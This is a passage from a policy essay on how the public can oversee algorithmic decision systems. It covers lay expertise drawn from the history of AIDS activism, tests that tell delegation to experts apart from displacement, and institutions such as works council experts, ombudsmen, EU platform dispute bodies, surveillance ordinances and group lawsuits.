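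Nguyen gives reoffending scores such as COMPAS as one example of where transparency is justified. Training in machine learning does not make anyone an expert on which idea of fairness a score should follow, and the developers are unlikely to belong to the groups that the scores affect most. This exception covers much of the software that scores people for benefits, jobs or loans, although specialists still know best how to turn a chosen idea of fairness into code.

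Metzen's general criticism of this debate, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, is that arguments about transparency often apply to only one form of it. That is a fair caution about Nguyen's argument, which is strongest against simple public measures that experts then try to score well on, as Nguyen acknowledges. It is much weaker against publishing a contract, a test result or a list of data sources. Avola's error rate, for example, would have required someone only to count, not to put a subtle professional judgement into words.

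Another worry is that openness will make people distrust experts who deserve trust. The philosopher Stephen John, whose argument Moore (2018) discusses, holds that many people have an idealised picture of how science works, so seeing the untidy reality may lead them to reject sound findings. Figdor replies that John's arguments look weak once one considers science journalism, because it is a key part of how scientific claims reach the public. In medicine, *Glass Hospitals* argues that trust depends more on doctors explaining things in ways that suit different patients than on a general rule of openness. A welfare adviser does similar work when she goes through a refusal letter with a client, but she still needs the agency to disclose what it did.

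If expert regulators took over oversight, they would understand more than the public does, but the public would still have to decide whether to trust them, and some regulators hope for well-paid jobs in the industry they oversee. Nguyen concludes that societies have to compromise between trust and transparency, case by case.

Part of Nguyen's argument can be used to defend laypeople against experts, because some reasons are fully convincing only to people who share an experience. Nguyen recalls a university that hired LGBTQ+ staff to support LGBTQ+ students because of their personal experience. When the staff proposed spaces reserved for those students, administrators understood the argument but did not feel how much it mattered. Something similar happened in Amsterdam when welfare clients objected to Smart Check and the pilot's manager thought them too emotional to persuade. The clients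 had to justify themselves in terms that were not their own, to specialists who lacked the relevant experience.

### Patients who learned the science

All three arguments assume a fairly stable line between experts and everyone else, but American AIDS activists shifted that line. Their history suggests that people without credentials can learn enough about a field to change how specialists work, so the public isn't limited to incomprehension or blind trust. It also suggests that people are changed by what they learn.

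In the 1980s, many people with AIDS thought that researchers were testing new drugs too slowly and under rules that suited the researchers. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Epstein (1995) identifies four ways treatment activists, many of them in the protest group ACT UP, won credibility. They learned the language of medical research, established themselves as representatives of the patients, joined moral arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in researchers' existing disputes about method. For instance, some researchers wanted tidy trials that excluded people taking other medicines, while others thought trials should include the kinds of patients who would actually use the drug. Activists backed the second group, which gave them credentialed allies.

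By the mid-1990s activists were voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs. They also served as representatives at the meetings where Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisers considered drugs for approval.

Proving that a drug prolongs life can take years, so one of the activists' main campaigns was to get the FDA to accept a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as earlier evidence that a drug works. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes the July 1991 meeting at which the FDA's advisers considered a drug called ddI. Early results showed that CD4 counts had risen modestly in patients who switched to ddI and fallen in those who stayed on AZT, the existing treatment. The advisers recommended approval by five votes to two.

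Deborah Cotton, a Harvard professor who voted against approval, feared that other companies would now seek approval with inadequate data. The following April the advisers reviewed a completed trial and concluded that the rise in CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit to patients. Her caution was still reasonable, because in 1993 the Concorde trial found that people who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts than those who started later but did not survive significantly longer.

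The activists deserved a say even if they were wrong about some drugs. Whether CD4 counts predict survival is a scientific question, but medical expertise does not settle how much risk a dying person should be free to take. The advisers treated their vote on ddI as more a practical policy decision than a scientific endorsement. Nguyen's point about fairness in COMPAS also applies here, because the specialists' knowledge covered only part of the decision.

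Few groups could repeat what the activists did. Gay communities already had organisations, experience of political campaigning and many members who were doctors, scientists or other professionals. Epstein notes that white, middle-class men dominated these communities, and that they had more political influence and could raise more money than is usual for an oppressed group. People claiming disability benefits have less of all this.

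Success also divided the movement. Epstein argues that expert cultures "significantly encroach upon and transform" those of the laypeople who engage with them. Other activists, some of whom wanted to keep protesting from outside, came to see those who spent their time with researchers as specialists. In 1992 several leading members of ACT UP New York's treatment committee left to found the Treatment Action Group, whose membership was by invitation. It could negotiate with scientists more easily than an open meeting could, but ordinary members of ACT UP had no vote in it.

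The activists also had power over the patients they represented. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, which published advice on treatments, told the FDA's advisers that long trials were becoming impossible because patients would not stay in them. Epstein calls this "more than slightly disingenuous", since Project Inform's own meetings and newsletters influenced whether patients stayed.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with those who do. A benefits campaigner with interactional expertise could question an auditor well without being able to build a scoring model. But gaining that expertise takes a lot of time among practitioners, and she could lose touch with the people she speaks for as a result.

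### Telling delegation from displacement

People delegate to specialists when the specialists pursue questions the public wants answered and the public can act on the answers. If the specialists or their clients decide what matters and everyone else just receives a conclusion, they have displaced the public. The arguments above suggest four tests for telling delegation from displacement.

**Can the public choose the questions?** Specialists have no special authority over what is fair or which risks are worth taking, and an audit limited to paperwork may miss what people most want to know. The people a system scores also need their own way to ask questions. If software scores disability benefit claimants for fraud, most voters will never claim the benefit and might ask only how much fraud the software catches.

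**Can the public choose or dismiss the specialists?** In New York and the EU, the audited company usually chooses them. Direct public control could also compromise auditors, because one who fears dismissal for an unpopular finding is no more independent than one who fears losing a client. Judges have secure posts for this reason. A reasonable test is whether someone who answers to the public, and not to the audited organisation, appoints the specialists and can remove them for dishonesty or incompetence.

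Non-experts can rarely judge a technical report on its own, but they can check specialists against rivals by noticing when another competent team disagrees and asking both to explain. The rivals need access to the same evidence and, ideally, different ways of thinking, because two reviewers who use the same kind of model may miss the same problems.

**Can the public obtain a remedy?** Without one, delegating scrutiny to specialists repeats the transparency fallacy, although the people reading the disclosures are better informed. The remedy might be a corrected decision, compensation or the withdrawal of a system, and someone must have the power to order it.

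An arrangement can fail one test and still be delegation. Parties to a lawsuit cannot dismiss the judge, but each can usually present evidence and appeal, and the court can order a remedy. The failure is more serious when people can neither decide what specialists examine nor get anything changed as a result, because the specialists' skill then hardly matters to them.

### An audit of the benefits agency

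Suppose the agency that refused the disability applicant hires a firm to audit its scoring system for three years. The contract requires the firm to check whether the scores are equally accurate for men and women and across age groups. The firm does careful work and finds that they are. The agency publishes the report and prints "independently audited" on its refusal letters.

Meanwhile, advisers at a disability charity notice that clients with gaps in their medical records win appeals more often, a pattern the audit did not cover. Of 60 such clients, 45 have won (75 per cent), compared with 40 of 100 other clients (40 per cent). Many of the clients with gaps have conditions that come and go, so they see a doctor only when they are ill. The advisers suspect that the software treats a gap as a sign of good health. They would need the agency's full records to be sure, because the charity chooses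 which appeals to support and may have picked stronger cases among these clients.

The charity asks the firm to investigate, and the firm replies that its contract covers only sex and age. The agency chose the firm, and the legislature has no say in the appointment. University statisticians offer to examine the records, but the agency refuses to share them, even under conditions that would protect privacy. The applicant can appeal, but she could already do that before the audit. The arrangement fails all four tests, although nobody at the firm has been dishonest and the agency may have improved its software before the auditors arrived. The applicant could even be worse off if she reads the words on the letter and decides that an appeal is pointless.

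Now suppose the legislature makes the agency add the charity's question to the contract. The firm takes a random sample of refused claims, and independent doctors reassess them without seeing the scores. The doctors find that the agency should have accepted 30 per cent of the refused claims with gaps and 10 per cent of the others. If the agency refused 2,000 people with gaps that year, about 600 of them should have received the benefit.

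People outside the agency have now chosen a question, and the answer has revealed a fault. The agency stops counting gaps against claimants, which helps future applicants. But the roughly 600 people who were wrongly refused still don't have their money, and nobody knows which of the 2,000 they are. If the applicant hears about the audit, she will learn that people in her position had about a three in ten chance of being wrongly refused. That is a good reason to appeal, but it does not prove her case.

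The outcome changes if the legislature also requires the agency to reconsider all 2,000 refusals without waiting for appeals. Caseworkers would ask each person for the missing medical evidence and decide again without the score. The applicant would get a new decision even if she had never heard of the audit. She would have relied on the charity's advisers to spot the pattern, on the auditors to measure it and on the legislature to act. She could still appeal if the new decision went against her.

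## Which institutions let the public act on what specialists find?

The disability charity in that example got a result only because a legislature took up its question, and few charities can count on that. Some institutions offer a more regular route, for example by paying for an expert to help the people affected or by requiring someone to hear their complaints. The complaint bodies with the best data handle disputes about social media. They usually decide for the user but often cannot make the platform comply.

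### Experts on the employees' side

German employees can elect a works council, a committee of colleagues that negotiates with the employer. Most members have no specialist knowledge of software. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before then, the council had to show that it needed one. The employer pays for the expert, according to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources.

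In Germany, an employer must give the works council the documents about a planned system. An expert can advise the council in its negotiations with the employer. The two sides agree on who the expert will be, what she will examine and her fee, and a labour court can decide if they can't agree. The employer generally needs the council's consent to use software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides deadlock, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Job seekers in New York can read bias audits but have no comparable power.

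Employers have some room to resist. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), a law firm's guide, advises that the right to an expert applies only if the company lacks the expertise itself. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* and the law itself mention no such limit. The difference matters because a company's own specialists answer to the company. A works council's power to withhold consent also has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT through employees' private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

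Only about a tenth of eligible German workplaces have a works council, although these tend to be the larger ones. Workers managed through an app have particular trouble setting one up. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes a Cologne ruling of March 2025 that a delivery area without its own management could not elect a council, because instructions from an app did not count as management. *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG* (Benecke, 2026) reports that the Federal Labour Court ruled similarly in January 2026. Local units run through an app can have their own council only if they qualify as an establishment or an independent part of one. The couriers may still be able to vote for a council elsewhere in the company, but software has replaced the local manager their own council would have negotiated with.

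Nobody seems to have published a count of how often works councils use AI experts, or of what changed afterwards. *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, a survey of 385 managers and 224 works councils in industries that use a lot of AI, found that about half the workplaces regularly used at least one AI application, so such experts have plenty to do. Better evidence may come from an official evaluation of the 2021 reform, which covers its effects as well as its implementation (IAW, *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)*). The Bundesrat (2025), Germany's upper house, has already concluded that works council law no longer gives employees enough influence over major business decisions.

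French staff committees can also call in an expert on new technology, usually paying a fifth of the cost. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered an employer to suspend AI tools it had started using before its committee finished giving its opinion. The ruling gave the committee a delay and a chance to influence the project, but no right to veto it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive extends the idea of a paid expert to people who find work through apps. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine the matter and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs, as long as these are proportionate. Governments can limit how often representatives may request an expert.

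The directive also gives individuals rights that Uber and Ola drivers had to pursue in court. A platform must give written reasons when it suspends or closes someone's account, and must answer a request for human review within two weeks. If the decision violated the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. These rights also cover self-employed people, but the paid expert is only for representatives of workers with an employment relationship, so a driver whom the platform successfully classes as self-employed loses that help.

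Most EU governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write all this into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. The day before the deadline, they counted three countries with the required laws, while about half of the other 24 were debating bills. Four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, identifies them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania.

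DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that the German government was still drafting its law in May. The main provisions of a Czech draft should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). Workers normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes its law. The expert clause has had no time to produce results anywhere. Even where it applies, platforms have to consult the representatives but do not generally need their consent, so the expert's findings will have less influence than they can in Germany.

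### Ombudsmen

The refused benefit applicant has no works council, but in most European countries she can complain to an ombudsman. The state pays, so this costs her nothing, and she doesn't have to understand the software. The ombudsman's staff can demand the agency's files, question its officials and look for the same fault in other people's cases, but in most countries they can only recommend a remedy.

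In August 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families far too harshly in the childcare benefits affair, which later brought down the government. The ombudsman had understood the injustice from the families' complaints and recommended an apology and compensation, but could not order the authority to pay. A parliamentary committee reached its own damning conclusion more than three years later.

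Australia's Robodebt scheme exposes a different weakness. From 2016 the government used it to demand money back from people who had claimed benefits. The scheme used no AI. Its software simply took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, the software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and she would appear to have concealed earnings while on benefits.

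The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. The report did not establish that the debts were unlawful, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about legal advice. An investigator who relies on an agency's files can reach badly wrong conclusions if the agency hides the important ones.

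Robodebt collapsed after Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. It later settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. People got their money back, though many had spent years paying debts they did not owe.

### Equality bodies

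Equality bodies deal specifically with discrimination. They too rely on public money and are usually free for complainants. Some can only advise, while others can take cases to a tribunal with the power to stop a practice.

A Finnish case closely resembles that of the borrower whose district counted against her. In 2015 a credit company refused to let a man buy building materials on credit. Its system had scored him on his sex, first language, age and home area, using statistics about how other people paid their bills. He had no record of missed payments and would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. He could hardly have collected the cases needed for that comparison himself, but the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took his case to a tribunal, which in 2018 prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

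The rules on proof also help complainants. In 2022 a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that she had shown enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The university therefore had to produce evidence to rebut it and could not simply reply that she had failed to explain how the software worked. After examining the university's evidence, the institute rejected her main claim in October 2023, concluding that the software had not disadvantaged her.

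An organisation can sometimes complain when no individual could, such as when a woman is never shown an advertisement for a mechanic's job. In February 2025 the same institute found that Facebook's system for displaying job advertisements discriminated by sex, showing some jobs mostly to women and others mostly to men. The women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint, using tests by the campaign group Global Witness. The decision did not bind Meta, Facebook's owner, though a court could take it into account.

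These cases are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how equality bodies handle the average complaint, because lawyers and campaigners remember the cases that made law.

### Second opinions on social media

The outside dispute bodies that hear complaints about platforms under the Digital Services Act publish far better figures. They rule on removed posts, suspended accounts, and abuse that users reported but the platform left up. There are eleven such bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

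Appeals to the platforms themselves correct far more decisions than appeals to outside bodies. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions internally and that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

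The outside bodies have grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when this Dublin-based body received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. These are its decisions during the year:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
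| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the user by default, because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users formally won 88 per cent of cases, but in most of those nobody at the centre had seen the post. When staff did see the content, they sided with the user 59 per cent of the time. The 59 per cent figure does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong, because people dispute the ones they think are mistaken and the platforms determine which content the centre sees.

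A default win can do little for users whose accounts have been suspended. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, but the centre received enough material to rule properly on fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those suspensions. Where the centre lacked enough material, users could at best get a procedural decision in their favour. The centre hears every week from people frustrated with the process.

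*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the Berlin body User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, although many of these also depended on missing information. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok and 53 per cent at LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so independent figures would be better, though a body trying to look effective would be unlikely to invent such a low figure for Meta.

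More than a third of User Rights' completed cases ended early, without a ruling, because the platform reviewed its decision and reversed it. Filing a dispute can evidently get someone at the platform to review a decision properly, although at one platform this happened only about 2 per cent of the time.

Campaign groups have used the system to document patterns as well as challenge single posts. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in more than 1,000 disputes from three groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up. It sided with the groups in 68 per cent of these cases, and with the Slovak group digiQ in 84 per cent of its cases. The groups could then present the platforms' failures to the European Commission without meeting the conditions for vetted researchers. But the centre knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried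 out its decision.

For *Rights without reach* (2025), the German campaign group HateAid went through the whole complaints process, reporting 301 pieces of illegal content, making 134 internal complaints and taking 50 cases to four dispute bodies. It concluded that the Act risked failing to protect users from digital violence unless regulators monitored platforms more consistently.

### Fees and independence

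The dispute system is one of the few designs here with experimental evidence. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute body made the simulated platform's decisions more accurate. But in their version the body's decisions were binding, and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The platform paid the body only when the platform lost, which gave it a reason to decide correctly the first time.

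The Act changed both conditions. It made decisions non-binding, partly for fear of privatising the courts, and it made users' fees optional. Because users can choose between bodies, any body that charges them loses cases to its rivals. Hungary's body charged about €10 and dropped the fee in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues argue that a system meant to improve decisions now rewards volume. Their argument draws on their work with an industry partnership funded by its platforms, so it calls for some caution, but they are right that the laboratory result does not apply to Europe's system.

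A fee would also keep out people who have good cases but little money. Making platforms pay more when they withhold content might be a better first step, since most default decisions happen because they don't provide it.

The dispute bodies raise the same question about independence as auditors do. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board. The figures give no sign that the centre favours Meta. A body that is paid per case has a more obvious interest in attracting complainants, and so perhaps in ruling for them.

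*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, found that the system is operating but needs clearer rules and better cooperation from platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lists carrying out dispute settlement decisions as one way for a large platform to reduce the risks it poses. The Commission could therefore treat repeated refusals to carry out these decisions as evidence that a platform has neglected its duties, which would give the decisions much more force.

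### A vote before the city buys

Complaint bodies act after harm has occurred, but some American cities and counties have ordinances that require officials to seek public approval before buying surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California passed the first of these in 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union has campaigned for others across the country.

Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance is among the strongest. A department that wants a new tool, such as a licence-plate reader, must write a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. The Privacy Advisory Commission, nine volunteers appointed by the mayor and councillors, discusses these documents in public and makes a recommendation. The elected council then votes, and if it approves the tool, the department must report on it every year. The city pays for the staff time.

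Residents can object to the whole project, which an audit of its accuracy would not let them do, and they can succeed. San Francisco and Oakland both banned their own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. But the privacy boards only advise. In 2023 San Diego's board recommended against police plans to put cameras and licence-plate readers on streetlights, and the council approved them anyway. Amsterdam treated its welfare clients' council in much the same way, but in San Diego, elected politicians had to vote in public before the system went into use.

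Voters can also weaken this kind of oversight. In March 2024, San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets the police try out new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

The boards can also fail to notice that a tool uses AI. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) reports cases under Seattle's ordinance in which city employees had not recognised that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. Most of these ordinances cover only surveillance, so a city could buy software for scoring housing applications without consulting anyone. Researchers can count bans, approvals and rejections, but they have little evidence on whether people in cities with ordinances suffer fewer wrongful stops or less discrimination.

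### Citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people chosen to resemble the population hears from specialists and then answers a question. The organisers pay the jurors. In early 2019, two juries of 18 people each met for five days in Coventry and Manchester, with support from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a health research centre.

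The jurors had to choose between AI systems that ranged from very accurate but unexplained to less accurate but fully explained, in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation instead of a criminal charge. The juries favoured accuracy in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

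This pattern is sensible because a stroke patient mostly needs the right diagnosis quickly, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to change or whether she has grounds to complain. The results, which Van der Veer and colleagues published in 2021, do not establish that explanations would help the applicant, and the experiments on loan decisions suggest that she might gain less than the jurors hoped.

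The exercise also forced a trade-off that may not exist in a given case, since a simple model sometimes predicts as well as a complicated one. The organisers also chose the question, so jurors who thought that no employer should screen people by software could say so in discussion, but their task was to compare systems.

The ICO drew on the findings for its guidance on explaining AI decisions, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. This gave the jurors more influence over a regulator than most people have, but the guidance created no new legal duties, and the ICO did not have to adopt their view. A legislature could give juries more power by promising to respond publicly to each recommendation, or by letting them choose which system an auditor examines next.

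### Notices that come with the decision

Affected people can't use a complaint body they have never heard of. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the head of Appeals Centre Europe says the centre received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024, when most people in the EU did not know such bodies existed. Platforms are supposed to tell users about them. The centre says TikTok planned to improve its notices by the end of 2025 but did not reply when the centre asked what had happened.

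Small obstacles can matter too. Facebook and Instagram users used to need 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content. Under commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to make the reporting tool reachable within two clicks and moderation decisions easier to challenge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

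Many researchers and officials favour disclosure in layers, with the amount of detail suited to each reader. For the benefit applicant, the first layer would be a page in the refusal letter. It might say that software scored her claim, that it recorded no medical appointments between March and September, and that she has until a certain date to correct this. It might also include a form and the phone number of a free adviser. The second layer would be her full file, which the adviser could request. The third, for auditors, would contain error rates and test results for all applicants. In the Avola workshops, the ombudsman's staff and campaigners wanted such different things that one document probably would not have met both groups' needs.

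No published experiment seems to have tested whether clearer letters lead to more successful challenges to AI decisions. The nearest evidence comes from *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), for which Bhargava and Manoli sent different letters to about 35,000 Californians who had not claimed an American tax credit. More people claimed when the letter was simpler and displayed the benefit more clearly. Letters may help less with challenges to AI decisions, because proving an agency wrong is harder than claiming money already on offer.

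Property tax is a closer comparison. Homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, can protest their tax bills, and Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner studied their decisions, partly through a large field experiment. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* reports that whether households protested depended strongly on how much effort it took and how much money it could save them. A ready-made appeal form might therefore help an applicant more than a better explanation of the model. An agency could test this cheaply by including one or the other at random in its refusal letters and counting how many decisions changed on appeal in each group.

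### Groups that can sue

People need an organisation with money and legal standing (the right to bring a case) to detect a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases. A letter will not help them do this. The best Dutch example concerns SyRI, a system that combined data from many government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

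In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so nobody could check whether it discriminated. The groups won without an expert analysis of the model because the court held the secrecy against the state. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The ruling protected people who would never have known that the system had flagged them. Dutch cities such as Rotterdam and Amsterdam still carried on with their own models.

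Legal challenges can succeed before a judge rules. In August 2020, Britain's Home Office dropped software that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court.

European rules on who can bring a case have gaps. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, but each country decides whether organisations can act without such a request. Another EU law, the Representative Actions Directive, lets approved bodies seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers, including over breaches of the AI Act. That covers borrowers, but generally not people refused a state benefit, even though they are no better able to pay for a lawsuit.

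Funding lawsuits is the harder problem. In many countries the loser pays the winner's legal costs, which can ruin a small charity. Foundations support some cases, often through specialist funds such as the Digital Freedom Fund, but the foundations choose the causes. Commercial funders want cases likely to make a profit, like the Uber drivers' claim. Legal aid served the public well in Robodebt, but governments control its budget and may be reluctant to fund lawsuits against themselves.

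A British procedure avoids much of this expense. Approved consumer groups can send a "super-complaint" about a whole market to the competition authority, which must respond within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The authority agreed that the problem was serious, and from January 2022 the financial regulator banned the practice in home and motor insurance. The regulator had also been examining insurance prices itself, so the complaint was not the only cause of the ban. Extending the procedure to software used by benefit agencies would guarantee the disability charity an answer to its question about gaps in medical records, though it would not guarantee a remedy.

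### The designs compared

Only the dispute bodies have results counted over thousands of cases, and those figures mostly come from the bodies themselves. The evidence for ombudsmen, equality bodies and group lawsuits is outcomes in well-known cases, which do not show how often such efforts usually succeed. Surveillance ordinances have a record of votes but not of their effects on residents. The case for workers' experts, citizens' juries and layered notices rests mainly on argument.

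| Design | Finding | Understanding | Acting | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works council expert | Employer must inform the council | Expert advises the council | Strong where the employer needs consent | Little known | Weak: legal powers, few measured outcomes |
| Platform workers' expert | Platform must inform representatives | Expert of their choice | Consultation | None yet; four countries met the deadline | Argument only |
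| Ombudsman | Person must know to complain | Staff investigate | Free complaint | Usually a recommendation | Moderate: documented successes and failures |
| Equality body | Person or group must suspect discrimination | Staff gather comparisons | Complaint, sometimes a tribunal case | Binding in some countries | Moderate: individual rulings |
| Social media dispute body | Poor notices from platforms | User needs no technical knowledge | Free online form | 69% got what they wanted at TikTok, under 7% at Meta | Strongest: large counts, mostly self-reported |
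| Surveillance ordinance | Public reports and meetings | Board questions officials | Residents speak, council votes | Some bans; councils can overrule boards | Moderate on decisions, weak on effects |
| Citizens' jury | Organisers supply the material | Several days with specialists | Recommendation | Influenced ICO guidance | Weak on results |
| Layered notice | Arrives with the decision | Short first page | Form and deadline included | Untested for AI decisions | Argument, plus experiments on tax |
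| Group complaint or lawsuit | Group looks for patterns | Group hires experts | Needs money and standing | SyRI stopped; Robodebt money returned | Moderate: large results in selected cases |
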